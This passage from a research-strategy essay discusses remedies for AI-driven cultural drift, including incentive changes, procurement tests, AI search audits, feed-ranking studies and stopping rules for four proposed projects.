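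Much of the evidence fits this view. LinkedIn turned against AI slop when the slop threatened its business, which depends on real professionals. Most attempts to reduce hostility in feeds have stayed in browser extensions. Changing one incentive could also improve thousands of later decisions that researchers will never hear about.

Incentives that one can change are hard to find. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing revenue from AI more heavily as it grows, and using some of the money to support human participation in important fields. That could pay for musicians and local newspapers, but it wouldn't lead platforms to show fewer angry posts. Suppose a platform earns $100 million with a ranking that promotes angry posts and $97 million with a calmer one. After a 20% tax, it keeps $80 million or $77.6 million, so promoting angry posts still earns more. To change the ranking, a tax would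 have to depend on the ranking itself, and officials would then have to measure anger and defend their measurements in court.

Institutions can influence AI products more precisely through what they buy. A city buying software to screen job applicants can refuse any product that fails a fairness test, which makes a fair product worth more to the company that sells it. Public broadcasters, universities and libraries can do the same when they buy search tools. This works only where an institution is the customer, so it won't do much about free social media.

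Changing incentives should come first for feeds and flattery, because companies know about these problems and profit from them. Incentives matter less for AI curators, because companies don't profit from the bias. Showing a company the bias and a cheap way to correct it may be enough, and insisting on reforming the whole advertising market first would delay an easy improvement for years.

### Could people or better AI deal with it?

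Users already influence AI companies without help from campaigners. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it tried to retire GPT-4o, an older model that many users had become attached to. They protested so strongly that OpenAI couldn't ignore them, and they acted faster than any regulator could have.

Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that this was an early example of an unplanned culture in which people demanded resources for an AI. He agreed, though, that it wasn't disempowerment, since the users got what they wanted. He worries about a later stage, when people make fewer of the decisions and their wishes have less effect on which models survive.

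Duvenaud gave a similar answer to Tom Davidson's argument that people will keep shaping culture as long as they have money to spend on it. He accepted that human buyers would support a niche of culture made for them. But he expects that niche to be small beside a much larger and faster economy in which machines mostly deal with other machines, and he doubts that it would be secure. As long as people's votes still mattered, there would also be strong pressure to change their minds.

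That stage may never come, but the rest of the argument can be tested against smaller cases now. Choice works best against harms that people can see and trace, as GPT-4o's users could. A job applicant who missed an interview because they wrote their own prose can't trace the harm, and neither can a reader who never sees the page a search engine ranked sixth. Relying on choice is therefore most reasonable for products people use knowingly, such as AI companions or songs with clear labels, and least reasonable for AI curators.

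If AI systems will soon be able to design audits and analyze the results for very little money, a person who spends five years on that work now may advance it by only a few months. But future systems can't interview people as they were in 2026, save web pages that have since vanished, or make a company adopt their recommendations. Expecting much more capable AI soon is therefore a reason to favor projects that collect records or establish a public duty to test over work on better ways to correct embeddings.

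### When one remedy undoes another

One driver of cultural drift can partly undo progress on another. Suppose a developer retrains a chatbot so that 40% of its metaphors for time compare it to a river, down from 80%. Users post these metaphors on a feed that shows each river post twice as often as any other, because familiar lines get more likes. The share of river metaphors that readers see falls from 89% to 57%, still well above the chatbot's 40%.

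A remedy for one driver can also make another worse. If the language models that score posts for a new ranking favor AI prose, a platform that adopts the ranking could make its feed calmer but also push human writers down. The platform could check for this beforehand by having the models score human and AI versions of the same posts. Researchers who compare new rankings should run the same check, since an experiment that measures only people's political feelings would not detect this effect.

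Some remedies reinforce each other. If search engines stopped favoring AI text, spammers would earn less from publishing it, so less of it would end up on the web and in later models' training data.

Competition constrains what any single company or country can do. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the more people gain by evading it. A company that makes its chatbot less flattering may lose users to a rival, and a country that restricts AI may fall behind one that doesn't. In the worst case, the most powerful economies would be those whose people had the least say. This is a good reason to prefer remedies that sacrifice little. For example, companies would have little reason to evade a rule requiring a less biased search model if that model found the right page just as often.

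International agreements can help with expensive limits, but if states protect people from harmful AI culture by deciding what may circulate, they gain power over how citizens understand the world, including how they judge the state. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. Similarly, if people who have lost their jobs to AI come to depend on government payments, the government needs their taxes less and has more power over their lives. Giving voters more control over the state doesn't fully solve this problem, because harmful cultural change can alter what voters ask for.

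Governments can reduce this danger by regulating tests and access to data instead of opinions. For example, they could require a search company to publish how often it favors AI text, which would give a minister very little control over what people read. A minister would have a lot of control if the law required a third of results to express approved cultural values, even if a well-meaning assembly wrote the first list.

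### Four projects and when to stop them

**An audit of live AI curators.** This could build on *Synthetic Sources?*, which found that AI had written about 16% of the cited pages that could be checked. The share was 7.3% for ChatGPT, 9.4% for Perplexity, 14.7% for Gemini and 27.8% for Copilot. These figures are probably too low, because the detector missed about 31% of articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-made. Publishing matched human and AI pages, as suggested earlier, would avoid detection errors and show whether the engines prefer either kind.

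The audit needs to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 55–45 preference, an engine would have to choose between the two versions in about 800 different pairs. For a 60–40 preference, about 200 pairs would be enough. A team of three might manage this in a year. The greatest risk is that the engines ignore new and obscure pages altogether, but a trial with 50 pairs would show within a few weeks whether this happens.

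If AI pages won half of 800 choices, the plausible range for their true share would be about 46.5% to 53.5%. That would rule out a preference as strong as 55–45 for that engine and kind of page. If all the main engines gave similar results, the team should move its effort from search to hiring or shopping, where laboratory preferences were much larger.

The trial suggested earlier, comparing ordinary writing assistants with more varied ones, could recruit 600 people to write four short pieces each over two months. Readers would then see ten pieces in a row from one group, and the researchers would ask which set was more enjoyable and which was more varied.

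If the pieces written with the varied assistant were as similar to one another as the other group's, the assistant wouldn't be making culture more varied, perhaps because writers kept choosing the familiar suggestion. If the pieces were more varied but readers liked them less as a set, there would be no case for changing the default. Either result would be a reason to stop developing varied assistants for ordinary writers, though drug designers might still want them.

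If X has really started showing fewer posts that provoke anger, people who post there should gradually write fewer of them. Researchers with saved posts could test this by following the same few thousand people on X and on another platform, from a year before the change to a year after it. They would need the other platform for comparison because an election or a war could make people angrier everywhere.

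The team would first have to confirm that the feed changed, using internal data or saved copies of what users saw. If it can't do that within six months, it should look for another platform. If the feed became much calmer but people's posts on X changed no more than the same people's posts elsewhere, the idea that rankings change what gets posted would look much weaker, and feed researchers could go back to studying readers.

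A campaigner could ask cities, hospitals and universities to buy software that screens job applicants only from companies that pass a résumé test like the one suggested earlier for New York. One large buyer might be enough to change a product that hundreds of other employers use, including those that never reply to campaigners.

A researcher should run the test on five or six products before the campaign begins. If none of them picks AI summaries noticeably more often than people do, there is nothing to campaign about. If any do, the campaigner should approach about 20 buyers, and stop after a year if none has put the test into a contract.
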